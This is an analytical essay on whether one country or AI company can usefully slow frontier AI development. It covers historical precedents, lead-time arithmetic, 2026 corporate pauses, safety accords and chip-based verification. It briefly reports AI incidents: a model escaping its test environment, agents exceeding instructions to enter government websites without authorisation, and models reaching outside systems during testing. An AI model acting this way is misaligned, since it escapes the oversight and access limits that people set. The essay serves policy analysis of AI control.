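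The competitive advantage from editing embryos would take decades to appear because the children would have to grow up first. A government that held back and changed its mind ten years later would have lost very little. The restraint may also weaken if the technique becomes safer and companies can profit from it. By 2025, at least one American start-up had raised money for research on embryo editing.

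### Technologies that nobody pursued

Beyond genetics, Grace's list includes nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering and much medical research. Grace writes that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills half a million people a year. Grace concludes that people regularly slow down valuable technologies for safety or ethical reasons, and that economic pressure is weaker than most people think. Penicillin is one of Grace's examples. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn this into a drug until 1939, although hundreds of thousands of Americans were dying of bacterial infections every year.

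In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas describes a larger collection of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. His preliminary list has about 160 candidates, many of which needed further study. They include radiological "death dust", a plan by Teller for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, nuclear-powered aircraft and an early Soviet version of the internet. Maas argues that people are too pessimistic about restraint because the weapons that countries built are better remembered than the ones they didn't build.

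This is a fair point, but a list of successes doesn't show how often restraint succeeds. It leaves out the times when somebody proposed restraint and lost the argument, as Oppenheimer did. Many of the entries may also not be cases of restraint. Penicillin went undeveloped for a decade because hardly anyone saw its value. Maas suggests that American drivers gave up electric cars in the early twentieth century partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also heavy and gave the cars a short range. Armies may have abandoned death dust because it wasn't a very good weapon. Maas acknowledges that motives are often hard to work out, and Grace says of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons that "maybe these just aren't useful".

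A case of restraint counts against the arms-race argument only if the technology would have worked, the country that gave it up wanted it, and a rival could have gone ahead. Few cases on either list clearly meet all three conditions.

A better approach would be to count how many of the countries that considered a particular technology held back. Maas comes close to this for nuclear weapons. Between 31 and 38 countries started or considered a programme, and most abandoned it. Only ten have ever built their own weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled them. That is a good record for a technology of such obvious military value. However, many of the countries that stopped had a promise of protection from the United States or were under heavy pressure from it. None of them was leading the race, so the record is much better evidence that followers can hold back than that leaders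 can.

### How AI compares

Four features help explain why some of these attempts worked better than others: how valuable the technology was to armies, whether rivals could see what each other was doing, how profitable the technology was, and whether coming second would be ruinous. The table gives a rough judgment for each case.

| Case | Military value | Visible to rivals? | Commercial profit | Would coming second be ruinous? | What happened |
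|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | High | Tests were, design work wasn't | None | Many thought so, probably wrongly | Nobody held back |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–1961 | High | Yes, for large tests | None | No | Rival matched it for almost three years |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Low for a nuclear power | Hardly at all | None | No | Rival signed a treaty and cheated |
| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Low by then | Partly | None | No | Rival matched most of it |
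| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Uncertain | Mostly, through publication | Little at first | No | Civilian scientists complied |
| Editing human embryos | Low | Eventually | Some | No | Mostly holding |
| AI, 2026 | High | Data centres are, methods aren't | Very high | Disputed | |

AI's military value is comparable to that of the hydrogen bomb. Nixon and Bush gave up weapons that their own advisers no longer thought they needed. No country in the table permanently gave up a capability that its government considered vital, so these cases offer no precedent for the United States or China doing so with AI. The test moratorium is more encouraging for slowing AI, because both sides paused testing even though it mattered a great deal to them. But they kept their existing weapons, just as a country that slowed work on new AI models would keep the ones it had.

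The moratorium probably held for longer than the ban on biological weapons because violations were easier to see. Soviet scientists could make anthrax in what looked like a drug factory, but they couldn't hide a hydrogen bomb going off. AI is somewhere between the two. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, and its electricity use is hard to hide. But the photographs can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and a better training method may fit in a short document.

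AI differs most from the other cases in the profit at stake. Hydrogen bombs and weaponised anthrax were not sold to the public, while AI already has more than a billion users. Ferguson estimates that the industry may need up to $9 trillion of investment over the next five years. Maas argues that past restraint was easier partly because the technologies took a long time to develop and produced nothing profitable along the way, whereas AI companies have a new product to sell every few months. Nuclear power and genetically modified crops show that restraint is possible even when there is money to be made, but the country that slows down can lose business. American power companies ordered no new nuclear reactors for about three decades after the late 1970s, and China now builds far more reactors than the United States does.

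Maas also thought in 2022 that public aversion, which had helped bring about restraint in the past, was weak or missing for AI. It has grown since then. Ferguson cites a poll in which 76 percent of Americans said AI needs regulation, and reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 data-centre projects worth $156 billion in 2025. Public opposition helped slow nuclear power in much the same way, one site at a time. But public opposition affects democracies much more than China, so it could produce the one-sided restraint that proponents of the arms-race argument fear.

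The first four premises of the argument are about whether coming second in AI would be ruinous, and past fears are an imperfect guide to that. Americans feared they might lose the races for the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the ICBM, but they were ahead in each at the time or soon afterwards. That is a reason to be suspicious when officials say a rival is about to pull away. It doesn't prove that losing would have been harmless, since Germany could have done terrible things with the only atomic bombs in the world.

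The United States could probably have tolerated getting the hydrogen bomb second, because it could still have destroyed Soviet cities with the weapons it had. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons today, which would also deter an AI-equipped rival from invading, unless the rival's AI could find a way to disable them. Nuclear weapons wouldn't stop a rival from using better AI to take over export markets or steal secrets, but a country can survive those losses and try to catch up.

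## What could one country or company achieve by slowing down now?

People who say that unilateral restraint cannot work may have any of these policies in mind:

- A country stops developing frontier AI for good, whatever its rivals do.
- It spends part of its lead, slowing down for a while and speeding up again before a rival draws level.
- It slows down for a fixed period and offers to continue if its rivals slow down too.
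- It takes a step that costs it little speed, such as letting in outside inspectors, and hopes that others will copy it.

Premise 5 is a decisive objection only to a permanent stop. If the United States stopped permanently with a six-month lead and China continued at its current pace, Chinese labs would catch up in about six months. The world would then face the same dangers slightly later, with China in the lead. The people running the leading companies don't want a permanent stop. Amodei calls stopping infeasible and undesirable. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI."

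A country or company with a lead can use it to gain a limited amount of time, even if no rival ever slows down. It could also slow down temporarily to invite a rival to do the same, and three months at half speed would use up at most a month and a half of a six-month lead. It would be harder to find out whether the rival had slowed down too. Estimates of the American lead in mid-2026 ranged from about four to eight months, so nobody could tell from benchmark scores whether it had shrunk by six weeks. Someone would have to check what the Chinese labs were doing.

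### How much time a lead buys

Suppose the leader is *T* months ahead and both sides are advancing at the same speed. The leader then slows to a fraction *s* of its full speed. A share *a* of the follower's progress is independent of the leader and continues as before. The rest comes from copying and learning from the leader, so it slows to the same fraction *s*. Each month, the follower gains

*a* + (1 − *a*)*s* − *s* = *a*(1 − *s*)

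months of progress on the leader, and it draws level after

*T*/(*a*(1 − *s*)) months

If *a* is 1, this is the earlier formula for how long a leader can slow down before its rival catches up.

The delay to the frontier is the length of the slowdown multiplied by 1 − *s*, which equals *T*/*a* by the time the follower catches up. Because *s* cancels out, a complete stop produces the same total delay as working at half speed, but the follower catches up sooner. The table assumes a six-month lead.

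| Share of the follower's progress that is independent (*a*) | Months at half speed before the follower draws level | Total delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 months |
| 0.75 | 16 | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 24 | 12 months |
| 0.25 | 48 | 24 months |

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. Acting alone with a six-month lead, the United States could get one extra year only if *a* were 0.5 or less, and two only if it were 0.25 or less. In either case, it would have no lead left at the end. If it wanted to keep three months of that lead, it would get half as much extra time.

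A longer lead gives the leader proportionately more time to manage risks. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the American lead over China, both to gain this time and to strengthen the American position in negotiations. But if American companies extend the lead by going faster, they reach dangerous systems sooner and may lose the time they hoped to gain. Extending the lead by slowing China down doesn't have this drawback.

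### How much does China depend on American progress?

Nobody has measured *a*, which is roughly the fraction of their present speed that Chinese labs would keep if they lost all access to American work. It is below 1 because these labs draw on American work through distillation, published research and hiring.

A crackdown on distillation could provide some evidence about *a*. Ahmed warned in November that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. If the lag grew from six months to nine over a year, Chinese labs would have advanced at three quarters of the American speed. That would suggest that *a* is about 0.75 if the crackdown were the only cause and had stopped all copying. But Ahmed also cited export controls on chips, which slow the independent part of China's research, and Chinese labs can still read American papers.

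The formula probably overstates what a short slowdown would achieve. Chinese labs learn from American models that are already on sale, and these would remain available after American companies slowed down. A lab six months behind could keep copying them for some time before it had little left to learn from them. Until then its progress would hardly slow, as if *a* were close to 1.

The leader can also cut off access while slowing down. Suppose *a* is 0.5 and the United States somehow stops all copying. Chinese labs would advance at half their old speed, and American companies could work at half speed indefinitely without losing their lead. This is the best case for Amodei's policy of combining pacing with export controls. Chhabra told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor the United States could control in China's ability to catch up.

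However, no government could stop all copying while American companies sell their models to the public and publish research. Cutting China off also makes it harder to win its cooperation, which would be worth more than a few extra months.

### One company among several

A single company can delay the frontier by much less time. If its nearest American competitor is independent of it and one month behind, stopping completely delays the frontier by one month. If the company isn't ahead, stopping has no direct effect on the frontier.

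A country or company that slows down alone can still make its own accidents less likely. Suppose four companies each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. The chance that at least one does is 18.5 percent. If one company stops and the others carry on exactly as before, that chance falls by nearly a quarter, to 14.3 percent. This reduction could disappear if the company's customers and researchers moved to a more reckless competitor.

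Amodei thinks a company can also influence its rivals by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In his November essay, he says that when people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he tells them to mention it to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A company can therefore argue for staying ahead whether it wants to race or to set an example, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive it has.

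### OpenAI's pauses

Puel (2026) recalled in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that, as recently as January 2026, Amodei thought slowing AI was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. Over the next year, companies began trying to slow it.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cited two reasons for concern, the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to count as "Critical" under the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. The company said it planned to secure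 its research environments, monitor more of its models' written reasoning and do more alignment research.

The pause in training didn't delay GPT-6 Astra for long. OpenAI had released it by September 11, when Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs.

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again in late September, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. On September 28 it also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

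Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI later described the September pause as coming "at a real competitive cost". The company still produced GPT-6.2 Astra by November, so the harm was evidently bearable. The pauses show that a leading company can hold back without a law or an agreement and remain among the leaders. They provide less evidence about a slowdown lasting a year. OpenAI alone decided when to stop and when it was safe to resume, and an executive worried about competitors could decide to resume too early.

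### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September plan has three steps, which countries and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
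3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step, admitting independent evaluators, immediately and regardless of what other companies did. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Puel described the measures as modest and called them the first that a lab had committed to unilaterally, although OpenAI had paused its training less than four weeks earlier. The measures do little to limit speed, since a company can admit evaluators and then go as fast as it likes. Their main value is that rivals have a reason to believe later promises about speed if independent people can check them.

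The endorsements from Altman and Musk didn't commit OpenAI or xAI to a particular pace, and in January Hassabis supported a pause only if every competitor joined.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of protection that companies developing frontier models should have:

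- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking into systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the company's board that oversees all of this and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties and leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later. According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs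 sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

Amodei sees the accord as recommending steps similar to the one Anthropic had taken alone. The signing came seventeen days after his essay, which is at least consistent with the idea that a first step can lead others to follow. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models reached outside systems during testing, which gave the White House its own reason to act. The requirement had also become weaker by the time of the accord, since an outside auditor who assesses a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator with an employee's access.

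### Limits on speed and limits on intelligence

In November, Amodei proposed that Congress legislate on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, allow tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from completely taking over its own improvement, and would pace frontier development. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise these steps over time. It had also begun working with embedded evaluators.

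OpenAI's proposals later that month focused on limiting how capable a model may be. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs adopt common limits based on *perplexity*, another way of expressing pretraining loss, and other measurements. As Kaplan describes the idea, each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Altman and Brockman adopted this approach on November 30, adding that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. But Constantin noted that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

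Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing the company's figures and offering to work on shared measures. He also warned that limits on perplexity would be easy to game and would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which perplexity doesn't measure.

Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. It compares open-weight models that had the same perplexity but came out at different times. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the same is true of the leading closed models, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it is, especially if the cap left reinforcement learning and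 longer reasoning as the only ways to improve.

That estimate gives a possible value for *s*. If only American companies adopted the cap, and Chinese progress were fully independent of American progress, a six-month lead would last 12.5 months at 52 percent of full speed. Over the confidence interval, it would last from about 9 to 24 months.

| 2026 | Step | What anyone has to do | Limit on speed or capability |
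|---|---|---|---|
| August and September | OpenAI's pauses | OpenAI decides for itself when to resume | Temporary, for one company |
| September | Amodei's three steps | Anthropic promised to admit evaluators | Proposed for later |
| September | White House accord | Six companies promised controls, audits and oversight, with no legal force | None |
| November | Amodei's five principles | Nothing unless Congress passes a law, though Anthropic says it has taken first steps | Proposed |
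| November | Altman and Brockman's limits | Nothing yet | Proposed, with no figure |
| December | Kaplan's reply | Nothing yet, though Anthropic published its figures | Under discussion |

As of early December, the two most concrete acts of restraint were OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's admission of evaluators, and each company had acted alone. The joint documents cover more companies but require less of them.

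### Would China slow down?

Premise 5 combines two predictions: that the Chinese government won't choose to slow down, and that an American slowdown won't slow China anyway. The second is false to the extent that Chinese labs depend on American work, even if the Chinese government never chooses to slow down.

Apart from Trump's unsourced claim about Xi, the evidence on what Beijing would choose is mixed. Ding Xuexiang, a Chinese vice premier, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver can't step on the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. Chinese scientists have been more specific. In March 2024, a group including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio agreed in Beijing that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. That is close to the limit on recursive self-improvement that Amodei wants, but these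 scientists don't make Chinese policy.

The Chinese government can restrain its companies. In November 2020, it stopped the financial company Ant Group's stock market listing, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to start. Chinese regulators also require companies to submit public chatbots for a security assessment, mainly to control their output about politics. A government that acts this forcefully when it sees a threat to its authority might do the same about AI systems that nobody can control. It would first have to believe that the danger was real and that the United States wasn't exaggerating it.

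Contact between the US and Chinese governments has focused on incidents. In September, around a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting them, which Amodei welcomed. Neither the hotline nor the dialogue that Bessent described in November commits either country to slowing down.

A hotline could still affect the race. If an American company lost control of a group of agents and told Chinese officials exactly what had happened, those officials would have better evidence of the danger than any speech could give them. They might tighten their own safeguards, or they might conclude that American companies were in trouble and that it was a good time to catch up. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, about six weeks before they signed the partial test ban treaty. The hotline didn't cause the treaty, but the two governments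 made these modest agreements while they still distrusted each other.

An American slowdown would test premise 5, but only if China could see it. Chinese officials couldn't distinguish a private decision to delay a model from a technical problem. In September, Altman argued for shared standards at the UN Security Council, where China has a permanent seat, but Chinese officials would probably pay more attention to a published limit and an outsider who could confirm that American companies were keeping to it.

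### What could inspectors detect?

Evaluators can learn a great deal about a company that cooperates with them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic has published a first set of these figures and plans to let evaluators from several organisations monitor them. If a company had promised to slow down, a sudden shift of chips towards training would suggest that it had broken its promise.

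Perplexity is hard to check. OpenAI measured it on a sample of its own code, which other companies can't see, so comparing labs requires a shared set of text. Companies would have to keep that text out of their training data, because a model that had already seen it would predict it unusually well. A company trying to stay under a cap would be tempted to report the score of an earlier or deliberately weakened version of its model, so an evaluator would have to choose the version and run the test.

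Countries would start with chips, because training a frontier model takes so many of them. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed having chips save occasional records of the model they were training. Inspectors could then take a sample of chips and compare these records with the training that the owner had declared. They wouldn't have to examine every chip. If a fraction *f* of the chips in a data centre had worked on a secret project and inspectors picked *n* at random, the probability of finding at least one would be

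1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1 percent of the chips had been used for the secret project, checking a sample of 300 would detect it about 95 percent of the time, provided that a chip's records always showed what it had been used for.

But inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about. The American smuggling case, which involved $2.5 billion worth of servers, shows how many chips can go missing even under export controls. Large sites are difficult to hide from satellites, so a country would probably have to spread a secret project over many small ones, which would slow it down. Inspectors would also struggle to detect a better training method or a small team working on one. As methods improve, a cheater needs fewer chips to reach the same capability, so a limit on chips alone becomes easier to evade.

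Verification is risky in a race between distrustful rivals, because an inspector who understands a company's training run can pass its best ideas to the inspector's own side. Evaluators embedded in American companies avoid most of this risk, and they could start to develop methods that governments might later use with China.

### Do calls to slow down serve the leaders?

Ma Jihua's suspicion that American companies want others to slow down while they continue seems reasonable. Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead. Anthropic lobbies for tighter chip controls on China, and since September 2025 it has refused to serve any company majority-owned by Chinese companies, wherever it is based. Anthropic was also planning to sell shares, and according to Basu, its leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. A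 company in that position would benefit from rules that kept its competitors from advancing.

OpenAI may also have lost less by pausing than it seemed to, because chips that weren't training a new model could serve paying customers. Siddiqui reported that demand for Astra had left the company so short of computing power that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

However, some of the companies' actions are hard to explain as self-interest. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures showed competitors more clearly where the company stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). By holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up sales of a model it had already built. Anthropic's evaluators are supposed to report incidents, including embarrassing ones.

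Who gains from a limit depends more on its design than on its sponsor's motives. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and both countries agree to work at half speed. The gap in capability stays the same, but China now needs 12 months instead of six to reach the level of today's American models. If both countries instead agree to cap capability slightly above today's best American models, American companies have to stop almost at once, while Chinese companies can keep going until they catch up.

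Amodei's "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" are closer to the first arrangement, and Altman and Brockman's thresholds are closer to the second. Chinese officials would have good reason to prefer a threshold. American officials who want to stay ahead would find it much harder to accept, because the United States would lose its lead even if China kept every promise.
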